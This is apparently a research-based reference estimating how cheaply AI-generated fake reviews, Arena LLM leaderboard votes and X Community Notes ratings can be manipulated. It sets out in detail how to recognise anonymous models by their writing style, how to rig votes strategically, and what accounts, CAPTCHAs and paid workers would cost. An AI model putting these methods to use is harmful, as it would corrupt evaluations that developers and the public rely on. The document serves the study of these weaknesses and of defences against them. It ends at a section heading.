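Language models have made fake reviews almost free to write. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (Lerman, Rigbi and Dover, 2026) lists OpenAI's prices for 2023 and 2024, and the reviews in its data average 33 words, or roughly 45 tokens. Generating 10,000 reviews of that length, each with a 200-token instruction, would have cost about $34 with GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023 and about 57 cents with GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, eight months later. Paying a person $1 an hour to write them, at two minutes each, would cost $333.

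Cheap machine-written reviews are also convincing. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) showed 300 people in the UK 25 real Amazon reviews and 25 written by OpenAI's o1 model. The participants told them apart with 50.8% accuracy, about the same as chance, and language models did no better. People tended to doubt positive reviews and were especially likely to believe fake negative ones. The researchers conclude that review sites need reliable checks that reviewers bought the product, because fakes can no longer be identified by their wording.

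It is harder to show that cheaper text has changed what people post. Lerman and colleagues examined 2.8 million Trustpilot reviews from the weeks before and after ten OpenAI price cuts and model releases. They compared unverified reviews, which anyone can write, with verified ones, which Trustpilot links to a confirmed purchase or experience. After these events, the share of one-star reviews rose 0.34 percentage points more among unverified reviews than verified ones, and the share of five-star reviews fell 0.46 points. The researchers suggest that firms were using AI to attack competitors.

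That explanation is possible, but the evidence is indirect because the researchers could not see which reviews AI had written. They expected AI to make reviews more alike, yet found no significant change in similarity or length. One of the ten events was a discount on a model for live conversation, an unlikely tool for writing reviews. However, Trustpilot had already removed the fakes it caught, so the true effect could be larger.

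New models, not price cuts, accounted for most of the shift. This makes sense if text was already so cheap that a further discount hardly mattered. Broker prices fit this explanation. In the 2026 price list, a verified review with text cost $12 more than a rating without text, although a model could write the text for a fraction of a cent. Brokers may charge more simply because their customers value written reviews more.

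Social media comments, which need text but no purchase, may have become cheaper for this reason, though part of the fall in price is because sellers often deliver extra comments. The NATO team paid 0.7 cents per comment in 2025. At $1 an hour, that would pay for less than half a minute of a worker's time, which leaves little time to write a comment by hand.

The table below puts these prices next to the labour cost of a considered judgement, which does not include an account.

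| Unit | Price | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.1 euro cents | 2022 | NATO StratCom COE figures, quoted by the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index |
| Comment | 0.7 euro cents | 2025 | NATO StratCom COE's test with adverts |
| Review without a purchase | From £4 | Probably 2022 | Which? |
| Review with a verified purchase | $25–30 | 2026 | beBOLD News |
| Considered judgement | 3–10 US cents | Not a market price | Two minutes of work at $1–3 an hour |

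## How many votes move a model up a leaderboard?

If a considered vote costs a few cents, the price of moving up a leaderboard depends mostly on how many votes it takes. Researchers estimate this number by adding false votes to published records of real ones and recalculating the ranking. In one of the largest of these simulations, models near the top needed about 300 to 1,200 false votes to gain one place. But the attacker had to submit tens of thousands of prompts to cast most of these votes, because the site chooses which two models answer each prompt.

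### Two models and 1,000 votes

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the gap between two models' scores determines how often one beats the other. On the Elo scale, which comes from chess and which Arena uses to display its scores, the formula is:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

Two models with equal scores each win half the time, and a model that leads by 400 points wins 10 times out of 11. To build a leaderboard, a computer starts with the votes and looks for the scores that make those votes most likely. With only two models, the answer is simple:

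A's lead = 400 × log₁₀(A's wins / B's wins)

Suppose A beats B in 520 of 1,000 votes. Dividing 520 by 480 gives 1.083, which corresponds to a lead of about 14 points. An attacker needs 41 more votes for B to put it ahead, 521 to 520.

If A had won 5,200 of 10,000 votes, its lead would still be 14 points, but the attacker would need 401 votes to reverse it. The number of false votes needed depends on both the number of honest votes and the gap in scores.

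### Why more models complicate the count

On a leaderboard with many models, some votes have more effect than others because a result moves a score in proportion to how unexpected it was. A model that leads its opponent by 400 points has a 91% chance of winning, so a win raises its score only slightly, while a loss lowers it about ten times as much. Voting against a strong rival can therefore help the target, the model whose rank the attacker wants to change, more than voting for it.

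The number of votes an attacker needs also depends on how many the model already has. To lift a model by 14 points against equally strong opponents, an attacker needs extra wins equal to about 4% of the model's existing votes, or 125 for a newcomer with 3,000 votes and 833 for an established model with 20,000. That gain might move the model up several places or none, depending on how many rivals score just above it.

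Random pairing is a bigger obstacle. If a site has 129 models and picks pairs at random, a given model appears in 2 of every 129 contests, or 1.6%. An attacker who needs 700 votes on that model has to submit about 45,000 prompts. Each prompt counts as an interaction, whether or not the attacker votes. With 300 models, the same 700 votes would take about 105,000 interactions.

Attackers can get around some of this by voting on other models, which can also change the target's rank. Suppose A, the target, and C have split 1,000 votes evenly, B has beaten C by 520 to 480, and A and B have never met. A and C have the same score, and B leads both by 14 points. If someone adds 41 votes for C over B, B drops just below C and therefore below A, so A gains a place without appearing in any of the new contests.

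### Seven hundred votes, 45,000 prompts

Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, simulated an attacker who recognises the target model with 95% accuracy and votes only when it seems to appear. The team included some of Arena's developers, who supplied the simulation software. The simulation used about 1.7 million real votes from 477,000 users, on a leaderboard of 129 models. The researchers recalculated the ranking after every 1,000 interactions.

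| Move | Votes on the target | Interactions |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 3rd to 2nd | 903 | 60,000 |
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 3rd down to 4th | 3,125 | 196,000 |
| 129th to 128th | 126 | 10,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |
| 129th to 79th | 1,304 | 85,000 |

The votes a model already has affect how many it takes to change its rank. The model in third place, an early version of GPT-4o, had 77,509 votes, almost four times as many as the model above it, and pushing it down one place took 3,125. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in fifth place, needed only 322 votes to reach fourth but 2,367 to reach third. Moving the fourth-placed model up to third took 1,236. Huang, Nasr and colleagues write that a move of one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes, but the moves that took 3,125 and 1,236 are exceptions.

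Low-ranked models needed, on average, about 30% as many votes as high-ranked ones to climb a few places. The model in last place had only 2,443 votes, and 1,304 more lifted it by 50 places. Moving Claude 3.5 Sonnet up four places took more than twice as many additional votes, though far fewer people would notice a model reaching 79th place.

The published vote counts may be too low. With a 5% false alarm rate, the attacker would wrongly detect the target in at least 2,200 of the 45,000 contests. The 696 votes match the number of contests in which the target would actually appear, so the count seems to leave out votes cast by mistake. Those votes would mostly cancel out in the ranking, but someone would still have to cast them, which would bring the total to nearly 3,000.

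Huang, Nasr and colleagues also tried having the attacker vote at random, or declare a tie, when the target model did not appear. Neither made much difference, and moving Claude 3.5 Sonnet to first place still took between 192,000 and 206,000 interactions.

### Recognising a hidden model

All of this assumes that the attacker can tell which model wrote which answer. Asking the models doesn't help much, because Arena filters out votes when a response contains a model's name. But models differ in style, such as in word choice or answer length, and software can learn to recognise these differences from labelled examples.

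Huang, Nasr and colleagues tested this on 22 well-known models. With suitable prompts, a simple program that counted words could tell the target's answers from other models' answers with more than 95% accuracy for most of the models they examined in detail. Using only the length of an answer, the program was right between 63% and 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The test favoured the attacker, because the program learned from dozens of answers to one prompt and then judged further answers to the same prompt. *InterPol* (Cho and Kim, 2026) used newer models and pairs of answers to many different prompts, with one answer in each pair from the target model. Word counts did worse in this test, but a language model trained for the task did well.

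| Target | Word counts | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 100% |

The harder test, rather than any change in the models, probably explains part of the drop for word counts. The trained software also did well when Cho and Kim showed it the answer without the prompt, which suggests that it had learned the models' styles and was not just judging how well they answered the question. All three models have since had successors, which may be easier or harder to recognise.

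### Using every vote

An attacker who votes only in contests that include the target wastes more than 98% of interactions on a site with 129 models. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found a way to use those other contests too. (Chatbot Arena is an earlier name for Arena.) In every contest, their simulated attacker chose the result that would most help the target catch up with the model one place above it. This repeats the effect in the example with A, B and C thousands of times.

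The team used a similar record of 1.7 million votes and 129 models. Their six targets had an average rank of 92. The table shows how many places the targets gained on average, assuming the attacker always knew which models were answering.

| Interactions | Votes on the target only | Votes in every contest |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 place | 5 places |
| 20,000 | 5 places | 10 places |
| 50,000 | 13 places | 22 places |

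Min and colleagues call all of these "votes", so their attack can appear to need more votes than the one in the Huang and Nasr study, which counts only contests that involve the target. Min and colleagues also tested a site that never showed the target. The target still rose five or six places when the attacker cast 20,000 votes on other models.

When 100,000 honest votes arrived at the same time as the attack, the gains shrank by only about one place on average. They shrank more when the attacker could identify the models in only half of the contests, where a gain of ten places fell to between four and six.

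Min and colleagues write in their abstract that an attacker can improve a model's rank with only hundreds of votes. That may be true for moving up one place in the middle of the leaderboard, but the smallest number of votes in their detailed results is 5,000.

Gains near the top were also much smaller. When the researchers repeated the simulation with the 22 models from the earlier study, voting in every contest raised the target by an average of about two places, compared with one for voting on the target alone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from fifth to fourth, and GPT-4o mini stayed fourth whatever the attacker did.

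Cho and Kim tested a simpler version on about 140,000 votes that Arena released in July 2025. Their attacker voted for the target and against the three top-ranked models, and ignored everything else. Moving OpenAI's o3 from fifth place to first took 22,200 interactions, compared with 45,800 for an attacker who voted only on o3. Reaching second place took 2,000 instead of 16,800. To reach first place, the attacker needed fewer prompts but cast more votes, 3,066 instead of 1,618, because more contests were worth voting in.

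Better recognition made less difference for a model that was already near the top. Software that looked only at the number of characters in an answer got o3 to first place in 26,400 interactions, compared with 22,200 for the best detector in the recognition tests. Llama 4 Scout, which started in 45th place, needed 109,100 interactions with the character-count method and 64,700 with the best detector.

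### Chosen prompts and added models

People can also move a ranking without casting false votes. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compares three kinds of manipulation (strategic voting, strategic prompting and strategic nomination) on a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models.

Min and colleagues used strategic voting. With fewer than 2,000 false votes, or 2% of the total, many models could rise by two or three places. With up to 10,000 votes, the largest gain was 20 places, and 23 of the 55 models could rise by more than ten. A simpler rule, which requires the attacker to recognise only the target model, raised a model by at most 15 places, but it could bring 15 models into the top five, compared with eight for the more elaborate method.

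These results assume that the attacker recognises the models correctly. In a separate test, Fleisig and colleagues identified most open-weight models, which anyone can download, with more than 80% precision. For three OpenAI models they reached only 40–50%, compared with 25% for guessing. They used a very simple method for the OpenAI models, so 40–50% is closer to the minimum an attacker could achieve than to the maximum.

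In strategic prompting, an attacker submits many prompts of a kind that the target model handles well and then votes honestly. This can work because a model's rank depends partly on what people ask, and the attacker doesn't need to recognize which answers are the target's. Reka Core rose from 33rd to 18th place when the researchers added contests in Hungarian. That 15-place rise matched the largest gain from this method, and some models moved with as few as 500 extra prompts. An unusual number of Hungarian prompts would be easy to spot, but the researchers also got gains of up to 14 places by sorting prompts by broader features, such as whether they called for creativity or mathematics.

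Strategic nomination means entering extra models to raise a target model's rank. The best choice is a model that usually loses to the target but beats the target's rivals. Adding up to ten copies of such a model raised the target by as many as 15 places, though one to seven was more typical. Only someone who can enter models on the site could do this. Fleisig and colleagues gave each copy the same results as the original, but on a real site the copies would need votes from visitors.

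The largest gain in the study, 45 places, came from combining chosen prompts with added models, without any strategic voting. But only nine of the 55 models rose by more than ten places this way.

All three methods exploit a weakness that scholars of elections have known about for a long time. In a Borda count, each voter ranks all the candidates. With three candidates, a first place is worth three points, a second place two and a third place one. Suppose five people vote as follows:

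| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |

B wins with 12 points to A's 11 and C's 7, even though three of the five voters prefer A to B. If C had not stood, A would have won by 8 points to 7. B's supporters therefore gain by nominating C, who has no chance of winning.

A's three supporters can respond by falsely claiming to prefer C to B. A still has 11 points, but C rises to 10 and B falls to 9, so A wins. The supporters changed the result without changing what they said about A, just as an arena attacker can help the target by voting on other models.

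The Bradley–Terry model has the same weakness because, when every pair of models meets equally often, it ranks them in the same order as a Borda count. Real arenas do not pair models so evenly, but the simulations suggest that the weakness remains. Fleisig and colleagues also cite research documenting strategic voting and strategic nomination in Kiribati, which uses the Borda count for some of its elections.

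### Fragile rankings without an attacker

A ranking can be fragile even if nobody is trying to manipulate it. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025; a different team from Huang and Nasr's) looked for small sets of real votes whose removal would change which model ranked first. Removing two of 57,477 Arena votes was enough to change it.

In both votes, one version of GPT-4 lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. When those votes were removed, it overtook another version of GPT-4. Such unexpected results affect a score most, so a visitor who clicked the wrong button could have caused the same change as one trying to manipulate the ranking.

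Rankings outside AI can be fragile in the same way. The researchers could change the top team in a set of 109,892 basketball games by removing 17 of them. The steadiest ranking of AI models came from MT-bench, in which experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions. The researchers had to remove 92 of its 3,355 votes, or 2.7%, to change the top model. MT-bench also included only six models, which may have helped, since a longer list is more likely to have two models with almost the same score at the top.

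Visitors to Arena can't remove other people's votes, and nobody would find the right two to remove by chance. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026), 30 random changes to the votes had almost no effect on the overall order, while 30 carefully chosen changes had a small but clear effect.

The same researchers put a new model first in the set of 57,477 votes by reversing three votes, removing five or adding nine. Huang, Shen and colleagues had done it by removing two, so the later method does not always find the fewest votes to remove.

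The nine added votes would be harder to cast for an attacker who, unlike the researchers, could not choose which models met. With 64 models and random pairing, any particular pair meets about once in 2,000 contests. If all nine votes had to be on the same pair, an attacker would need around 18,000 contests to cast them.

Many of these shifts in rank also mean very little. Two equally good models would produce a split of 520 to 480 or wider about one time in five by chance, so the 41 votes in the two-model example reverse a lead that might not have been real. Oyarhoseini and colleagues repeated their test, this time counting one model as ahead of another only if the margins of error around their scores did not overlap. Meeting this stricter standard took about 13 times as many changes on average. For 22nd and 23rd place in the Arena data, the number of added votes needed rose from 2 to 26.

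Removing a model can have a larger effect than changing individual votes. When the researchers deleted the most influential model and its contests, which made up 6% of the votes, 28 other models changed places, by up to ten positions. A site does something similar whenever it retires an old model and discards its results, so other models can rise or fall even if nobody votes differently.

### From old votes to the live site

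None of these teams tried to move a live ranking, which would have misled the people who use it. Their figures come from old votes, and the site has grown since. Arena's main text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes and about 300 models, according to Fleisig and colleagues.

In repeat simulations with between a quarter of the original data and twice as much, the number of false votes needed for a given gain rose roughly in proportion to the total number of votes. A leaderboard with ten times as many votes would therefore take about ten times as many false votes for the same gain.

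The table below extends this rule to 5 million votes. Fleisig and colleagues tested about 200,000, so the last column is only a rough guide.

| Simulation | Move | Interactions | Share of existing votes | Same share of 5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, Nasr and colleagues | 2nd to 1st | 45,000 | 2.7% | 135,000 |
| Huang, Nasr and colleagues | 5th to 1st | 206,000 | 12% | 617,000 |
| Min and colleagues | About 92nd to 87th | 5,000 | 0.3% | 15,000 |
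| Fleisig and colleagues | Up two or three places | Under 2,000 | Under 2% | Under 100,000 |
| Cho and Kim | 5th to 1st | 22,200 | 16% | 793,000 |

With 300 models and random pairing, the 135,000 interactions in the first row would include about 900 votes on the target. The simulations mostly left out the site's defences, so the figures also assume that the attacker gets past them. Cho and Kim warn that their numbers are useful for comparing methods but not for estimating what an attack on the live site would take.

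Arena's coding and search leaderboards are much smaller, with around 100,000 votes each according to Fleisig and colleagues, whose results should therefore apply there without much adjustment. On a leaderboard of that size, 2,000 false votes could move a model up two or three places.

New models are easier to move, even on the main leaderboard, because they have few votes. For a model with 1,000 votes, the minimum for a listing, 42 extra wins over equally strong opponents would raise its score by 14 points. Arena also tends to show new models more often to gather votes on them quickly. If a new model appeared in one contest in ten, an attacker could cast those 42 votes in about 420 interactions, compared with 6,300 if the site showed all 300 models equally often.

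The advantage would not last unless the attacker kept voting. By the time the model had 20,000 honest votes, the 42 false ones would add less than a point to its score. But a model gets much of its publicity in the days after its release, when a small number of votes can still affect its rank.

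## What would buying leaderboard votes cost?

In the simulation by Huang, Nasr and colleagues, moving a model from second place to first took 45,000 interactions. A Google account costs about 7 cents, so an attacker who used a new account for every prompt would spend about $3,150 on accounts. But one account can submit many prompts, so the actual cost depends on how many the site allows before it blocks the account or ignores its votes, and on whether software or paid workers submit the prompts.

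### Accounts, actions and a recognition tool

The same team's paper, *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, gives a formula for the cost of an attack:

attack cost = (N / m, rounded up) × price of an account + N × price of an action + cost of the recognition tool

N is the number of actions (interactions or votes), and m is the number of actions the site allows per account. The first term is the cost of accounts. If m is 100, 45,000 actions require 450 accounts, and 45,001 require 451. The second term covers anything the attacker pays for per action, such as a worker's wage or a CAPTCHA solution. The last term is a one-off cost for software that recognises the target model's responses.

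The value of m is the hardest to estimate. Arena tells visitors they can submit as many prompts and votes as they like, so the practical limit is how many an account can submit before Arena's abuse checks flag it. Huang, Nasr and colleagues suggest basing a limit on ordinary users' behavior, for example their median number of actions. The 477,322 users in their voting record cast an average of 3.5 votes each, so such a limit could be very low.

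The number of accounts needed also depends on whether the limit applies to prompts or votes. With a limit of ten votes per account, casting the 696 votes on the target would take 70 accounts, or about 290 if the attacker also casts some votes by mistake. With a limit of ten prompts per account, the same attack would take 4,500 accounts, most of which would never vote.

The team estimated that the recognition tool would cost up to $440 to build. An attacker collects 50 responses to the same prompt from each of 30 models. At up to 512 tokens per response, that is up to 25,600 tokens per model. The team used a price of $5 per million tokens for ten commercial models and $1.80 for 20 open-weight ones. Each prompt therefore costs up to 12.8 cents per commercial model and 4.6 cents per open-weight model, or about $2.20 across all 30. The $440 covers the 200 prompts for which the team collected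 responses.

Some models now cost much more. Arena (2026) lists Claude Fable 5 at $40 per million tokens, averaged over input and output. If all ten commercial models cost that much, the tool would cost about $2,200. But a developer promoting its own model could recognise many responses from its own records and might not need the tool.

On a site with no defences, one account could submit all 45,000 prompts for almost nothing each, so the $440 tool would be nearly the whole cost of the attack. An attack on Arena would have cost more, because Arena already had bot detection and other checks. If the site also refused to count repeated prompts, the attacker would have to pay for new training data throughout the attack.

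### The price of 45,000 interactions

Arena accounts have no known market price, so this estimate uses the price of phone verification instead. A reasonable low figure is $0.26, the average price of a verification code with a US phone number. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a study of fact-checking on X, gives a higher figure of $3, the monthly price of a cheap US phone plan. An attacker might need such a plan if a site rejected the numbers that code sellers use.

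At 100 interactions per account, the 450 accounts would cost $117 at the lower price and $1,350 at the higher one. At ten interactions per account, the 4,500 accounts would cost $1,170 or $13,500. Cutting the limit from 100 to ten raises the cost tenfold, almost as much as switching from codes to phone plans.

If software submits the prompts, the main cost per action is probably solving CAPTCHAs. Services that pay people to solve them charge $1 to $4 per thousand, according to *ThermoCAPTCHA* (2026). Even if the site showed a CAPTCHA for every prompt, solving 45,000 of them would cost only $45 to $180.

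AI models could solve the puzzles instead, but they were not clearly cheaper than human solvers when *COGNITION* (2025) tested them. The expected cost was less than 10 cents per success for easier puzzles, or less than $4,500 for 45,000. Six harder types cost ten to 100 times as much. AI prices and abilities have changed since then, but an attacker can still use human solvers.

If the site's bot detection can stop bots, the attacker has to pay people to submit the prompts. Selvam and colleagues put the cost of a rating at $0.05, based on ten seconds' work at California's minimum wage of $16.90 an hour. At that price, 45,000 actions cost $2,250. Workers in a click farm would earn much less, but submitting a prompt and waiting for two responses takes longer than ten seconds. At $1 an hour and two minutes per prompt, the labour for 45,000 actions would cost $1,500.

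Both totals in the table include $440 for the recognition tool. The software total also includes $180 for CAPTCHAs, and the total for paid workers also includes $2,250 for labour.

| Price per account | Interactions per account | Cost of accounts | Total using software | Total using paid workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.26 | 100 | $117 | $737 | $2,807 |
| $0.26 | 10 | $1,170 | $1,790 | $3,860 |
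| $3 | 100 | $1,350 | $1,970 | $4,040 |
| $3 | 10 | $13,500 | $14,120 | $16,190 |

In the cheapest case, the recognition tool makes up most of the cost. With paid workers, labour is the largest cost in every row except the last, where accounts make up 83% of the total. Accounts cost more than actions when the price of an account, divided by the number of interactions it can make, exceeds the price of an action. A $3 account that lasts for ten interactions costs 30 cents per interaction, six times the price of the labour. A $0.26 account that lasts for 100 interactions costs about a quarter of a cent per interaction, similar to the price of a CAPTCHA.

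The site gives the attacker the models' responses for free. At one to five cents each, 90,000 responses would cost the site and the model developers $900 to $4,500, which could be more than the attacker spends if the attack uses software.

### Failed accounts and discarded votes

The first correction is for accounts that never work. If buyers had to pay for failures, and Arena accounts failed as often as the US Facebook accounts that the University of Cambridge team tried to verify, each working account would cost $1.24 with the worse provider or $0.29 with the better one, instead of $0.26. The total for 4,500 accounts would be about $5,600 or $1,300, respectively. Anton Dek of the Cambridge team says that some platforms may also ban the internet address used for a failed registration. The formula doesn't include the cost of replacing addresses.

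Account removal is a smaller problem for an arena attacker than for someone who buys followers. An account limited to ten prompts could use them all in 20 minutes, so removal raises the cost only if it happens before then. If the site blocks half the accounts before they submit anything, the attacker has to buy twice as many.

Votes that the site accepts but leaves out of the ranking can cost the attacker more, because the attacker has already paid for the account and the work. If the site leaves out half the votes, the attacker needs 90,000 interactions to get the effect of 45,000. If it leaves out 90%, the attacker needs 450,000. The cost of accounts and actions rises in proportion, while the cost of the tool stays the same. The attacker would also find it hard to tell how many votes the site had counted, since the only visible sign is a small change in the model's score.

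These votes could be easy to find because an attacker who votes only when the target seems to appear would vote on only about 6% of prompts in the simulation, including those where they misidentify the target. Fleisig and colleagues recommend stopping people from viewing many comparisons without voting. An attacker could vote more often to look normal, but would then have to pay for more votes or for a tool that recognises more models.

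An attacker could also vote against top rivals, which halved the interactions needed to reach first place in Cho and Kim's simulation. This would save more than $1,000 in labour if the attacker used paid workers, but very little in the cheapest software case, where most of the money goes on the tool.

### A larger site with more models

Arena had about 1.7 million votes and 129 models when the team collected the votes for its simulation. By 22 November 2026, its text leaderboard had 9,241,799 votes and 427 models. If the number of interactions needed grew in proportion to the total votes, the same move would take about 249,000 interactions instead of 45,000.

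But that assumes the site still shows all 427 models, each equally often. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the site can retire a model from contests when, for example, its developer releases a newer version. Retired models can stay on the leaderboard, so a visitor might meet fewer models in contests than the leaderboard lists.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that 205 of 243 models were no longer active, according to The Decoder, leaving about one in six active. If the same share of today's models were active, visitors would see only about 67 of them, and each would appear in 3% of contests.

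This would cancel out most of the effect of growth. There are now about 43,000 votes per listed model, compared with 26,000 in the simulation, so an attacker would need about 1,160 votes on the target instead of 696. With 67 active models, those votes would take about 39,000 interactions. Growth alone is therefore a poor guide to whether an attack has become more expensive, because that depends on how often the site shows the target.

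How often a model appears in contests can vary widely. Singh and colleagues found that some models from Google and OpenAI appeared in as many as 34% of contests. At that rate, 696 votes would take only about 2,000 interactions. LMArena rejected the study's conclusions, but under its current policy it may show new and leading models more often. It also reweights votes to correct for uneven pairing, which keeps frequent appearances from biasing the scores but doesn't separate false votes from honest ones.

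The cost also depends on the gaps between scores. In November, seven points separated the top two models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon. To gain seven points against equally strong opponents, a model needs extra wins equal to about 2% of its existing votes, so a model with 20,000 votes needs about 400. The same gain would have moved Claude Opus 4.7 from tenth to fifth, because six models were within six points of one another. Moving up several places within the top ten could therefore cost no more than moving from second to first.

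### The cost of staying in first place

Honest votes keep arriving during an attack. Contrary Research, which covers private companies, reported that LMArena had collected more than 3.5 million votes by September 2025. If that total covered the same leaderboard, visitors have since added roughly 13,000 votes a day on average. The current rate may be higher because Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats in May 2026.

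During a month-long attack, honest users would cast about 390,000 new votes. That is only 4% of the total, so it would hardly change the cost of moving an established model on the leaderboard. But a new model's votes might double in that month, and the attacker could then need twice as many false votes for the same gain.

The cost of holding a score depends on the ratio of false votes to honest ones, which was 696 to 20,071 in the simulation, or 3.5%. Matching that ratio against 13,000 honest votes a day would take about 450 interactions a day. The number of models on the site doesn't affect this figure, because a target that appears rarely also receives few honest votes.

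Stronger models are a bigger threat to a bought rank. Between 1 September and 26 October 2026, Arena added models to its text leaderboard on 11 days, or about once every five days. Gemini 4 Carbon was not among them, but by 22 November it was in first place. Someone who paid to put a different model first in October might have kept the top spot for only a few weeks, though that could still be long enough for a launch announcement.

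### Low, middle and high estimates

The three cases below are this reference's own calculations. They cover the one-time cost of moving a model from second place to first, but not the cost of keeping it there.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactions that must count | 45,000 | 45,000 | 249,000 |
| Share the site discards | None | Half | Half |
| Interactions submitted | 45,000 | 90,000 | 498,000 |
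| Interactions per account | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Working accounts | 450 | 9,000 | 49,800 |
| Price per working account | $0.07 | $0.29 | $6 |
| Cost of accounts | $32 | $2,600 | $298,800 |
| Price per action | 0.1 cents | 5 cents | 5 cents |
| Cost of actions | $45 | $4,500 | $24,900 |
| Recognition tool | $440 | $440 | $2,200 |
| **Total** | **About $520** | **About $7,500** | **About $326,000** |

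In the low case, the attacker buys Google accounts, and the site neither stops the software nor discards any votes. In the middle case, the site's checks force the attacker to hire people, and a tenth of the phone verifications fail. In the high case, the site shows all 427 models equally often and blocks half of the $3 accounts before the attacker can use them.

The middle case is the most plausible of the three for a site with working defences, but its share of discarded votes and its limit of ten interactions per account are guesses. Its total would fall to about $5,200 if each account lasted for 100 interactions, and rise to about $31,000 if each lasted for only one. At the middle case's prices, holding first place would cost about $70 a day, or $2,100 a month.

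The low figure is probably too low for anyone starting from nothing, because it leaves out wages for the programmer who builds the software, which could easily exceed $520. The figure could be close to the extra cost for someone who already has the software and staff. If the site accepts votes without a login, the attacker might not have to buy accounts, but would still have to make the votes look as if they came from different visitors.

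### A second estimate, from X's Community Notes

Selvam and colleagues estimated the cost of manipulating Community Notes, X's system for adding fact-checks to posts. Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI, and they had its full scoring method, which X publishes along with the ratings. Their result is a useful check on the arena estimate because it applies a similar cost formula to a system where each account can rate a note only once.

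Any contributor can propose a note, and others rate it as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows the note to everyone only if it has support from people who usually disagree with each other, rather than just a simple majority. The researchers call this bridging. A thousand fake accounts that all seem to share one viewpoint would therefore have much less effect than in an ordinary vote.

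The system represents each rater's viewpoint as a position on a line, based on that person's past ratings. It predicts a rating as follows:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's score + (rater's position × note's position)

The last part of the formula accounts for support that comes from a shared viewpoint. The note's score is the support that remains, and it usually has to exceed 0.40 for the note to appear.

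Suppose half the raters are at −0.5 and half at 0.5. A helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0. The overall average and the raters' generosity are both 0.17, so the system subtracts 0.34 from each rating. A note that both groups find helpful scores about 0.66 and can appear, while one that only one group finds helpful scores about 0.16 and can't. The real system also applies a correction that pulls scores towards zero.

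A person's position depends only on their past ratings, so an attacker can create accounts that seem to disagree about most notes and then have them agree on one. In a simulation, 100 fake accounts with 100 past ratings each had positions spread between −0.4 and 0.4, which covers much of the range of real users.

The researchers then calculated how many extra ratings would push real notes over the threshold. They used notes less than two weeks old from January 2025, because X locks the status of older ones. The table shows the share of notes that would need fewer than ten extra ratings.

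| Notes with a score below | Accounts between −0.4 and 0.4 | Accounts between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (the threshold for "not helpful") | 0% | 0% |
| 0.13 (the lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (the lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (all notes below the threshold for "helpful") | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The study's headline figure is that up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes could be moved this way, but that requires accounts with more extreme positions than the simulated ones reached. With the positions they did reach, the figure is 7.0%. In both cases, the attack works mainly on notes already near the threshold, not on those that raters have clearly rejected.

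As on an arena, the most useful vote is sometimes a surprising one. If everyone who likes a note is close to −0.5, an unhelpful rating from an account at −1 can raise the note's score. The system fits a straight line through the ratings, and the note's score is the line's height at zero. The new rating tilts the line so that it is higher there.

### Why each rating costs about $3

The researchers estimate that ten ratings on a note would cost $30.50. Each account can rate the note only once, so ten ratings require ten accounts, at $3 each for a month of phone service. The ratings themselves cost $0.05 each, so accounts make up 98% of the total. Predicting how the system will score a note costs almost nothing, because X publishes the code and data.

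That estimate leaves out part of the preparation. Accounts must be at least six months old before they can rate notes, but the $3 pays for only one month of a phone plan. If the attacker had to keep the plans for all six months, the accounts would cost $180. Giving each account 100 past ratings at $0.05 each would add $50, bringing the total to about $230. An attacker could spread this cost over several notes by reusing the accounts.

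Ten ratings for $30.50 cost $3.05 each. In the table of arena costs, 696 votes on the target cost between $737 and $16,190, or about $1 to $23 per vote. The two estimates are fairly close per vote, but they are not fully independent because they share the same assumptions about phone plans and wages. Moving a leaderboard costs far more in total because it takes hundreds of votes instead of ten.

X has since added a defence that makes accounts much less useful to attackers. X asks some contributors for ratings through notifications or a special feed, then calculates a second score from their ratings alone. If the two scores differ too much, the note doesn't appear. Everyone can still rate any note, but attackers can't choose which accounts X will ask.

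Selvam and colleagues show why this helps with the example of a system that uses a random 1% of raters. An attacker with ten accounts would probably have none in the sample. Getting ten into the sample on average would take 1,000 accounts, raising the cost from about $30 to $3,000. Even then, the chance of getting at least ten would be only slightly better than even. A 95% chance would take about 1,570 accounts, or $4,700.

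Random pairing on an arena and random sampling of raters both make an attacker rely on chance. On an arena, one account can submit many prompts while waiting for the target model to appear, but with randomly sampled raters the attacker has to buy more accounts.

The 1% figure is an example, and the researchers do not say what share of contributors X asks or how much the new defence has raised the cost of an attack. Their estimate also leaves out several older safeguards. X looks for groups of accounts that often rate the same notes, which makes reusing accounts risky. It also recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. Another rule requires at least four helpful ratings from each side of the viewpoint scale, but this would add little to the cost because the fake accounts already cover both sides.

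The calculation also leaves out what happens after a note crosses the threshold. X then shows the note to many more people, some of whom will rate it. If they find it unhelpful, its score can fall and X may hide it again, unless the attacker buys more ratings.

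## Can thumbs ratings change what a model says?

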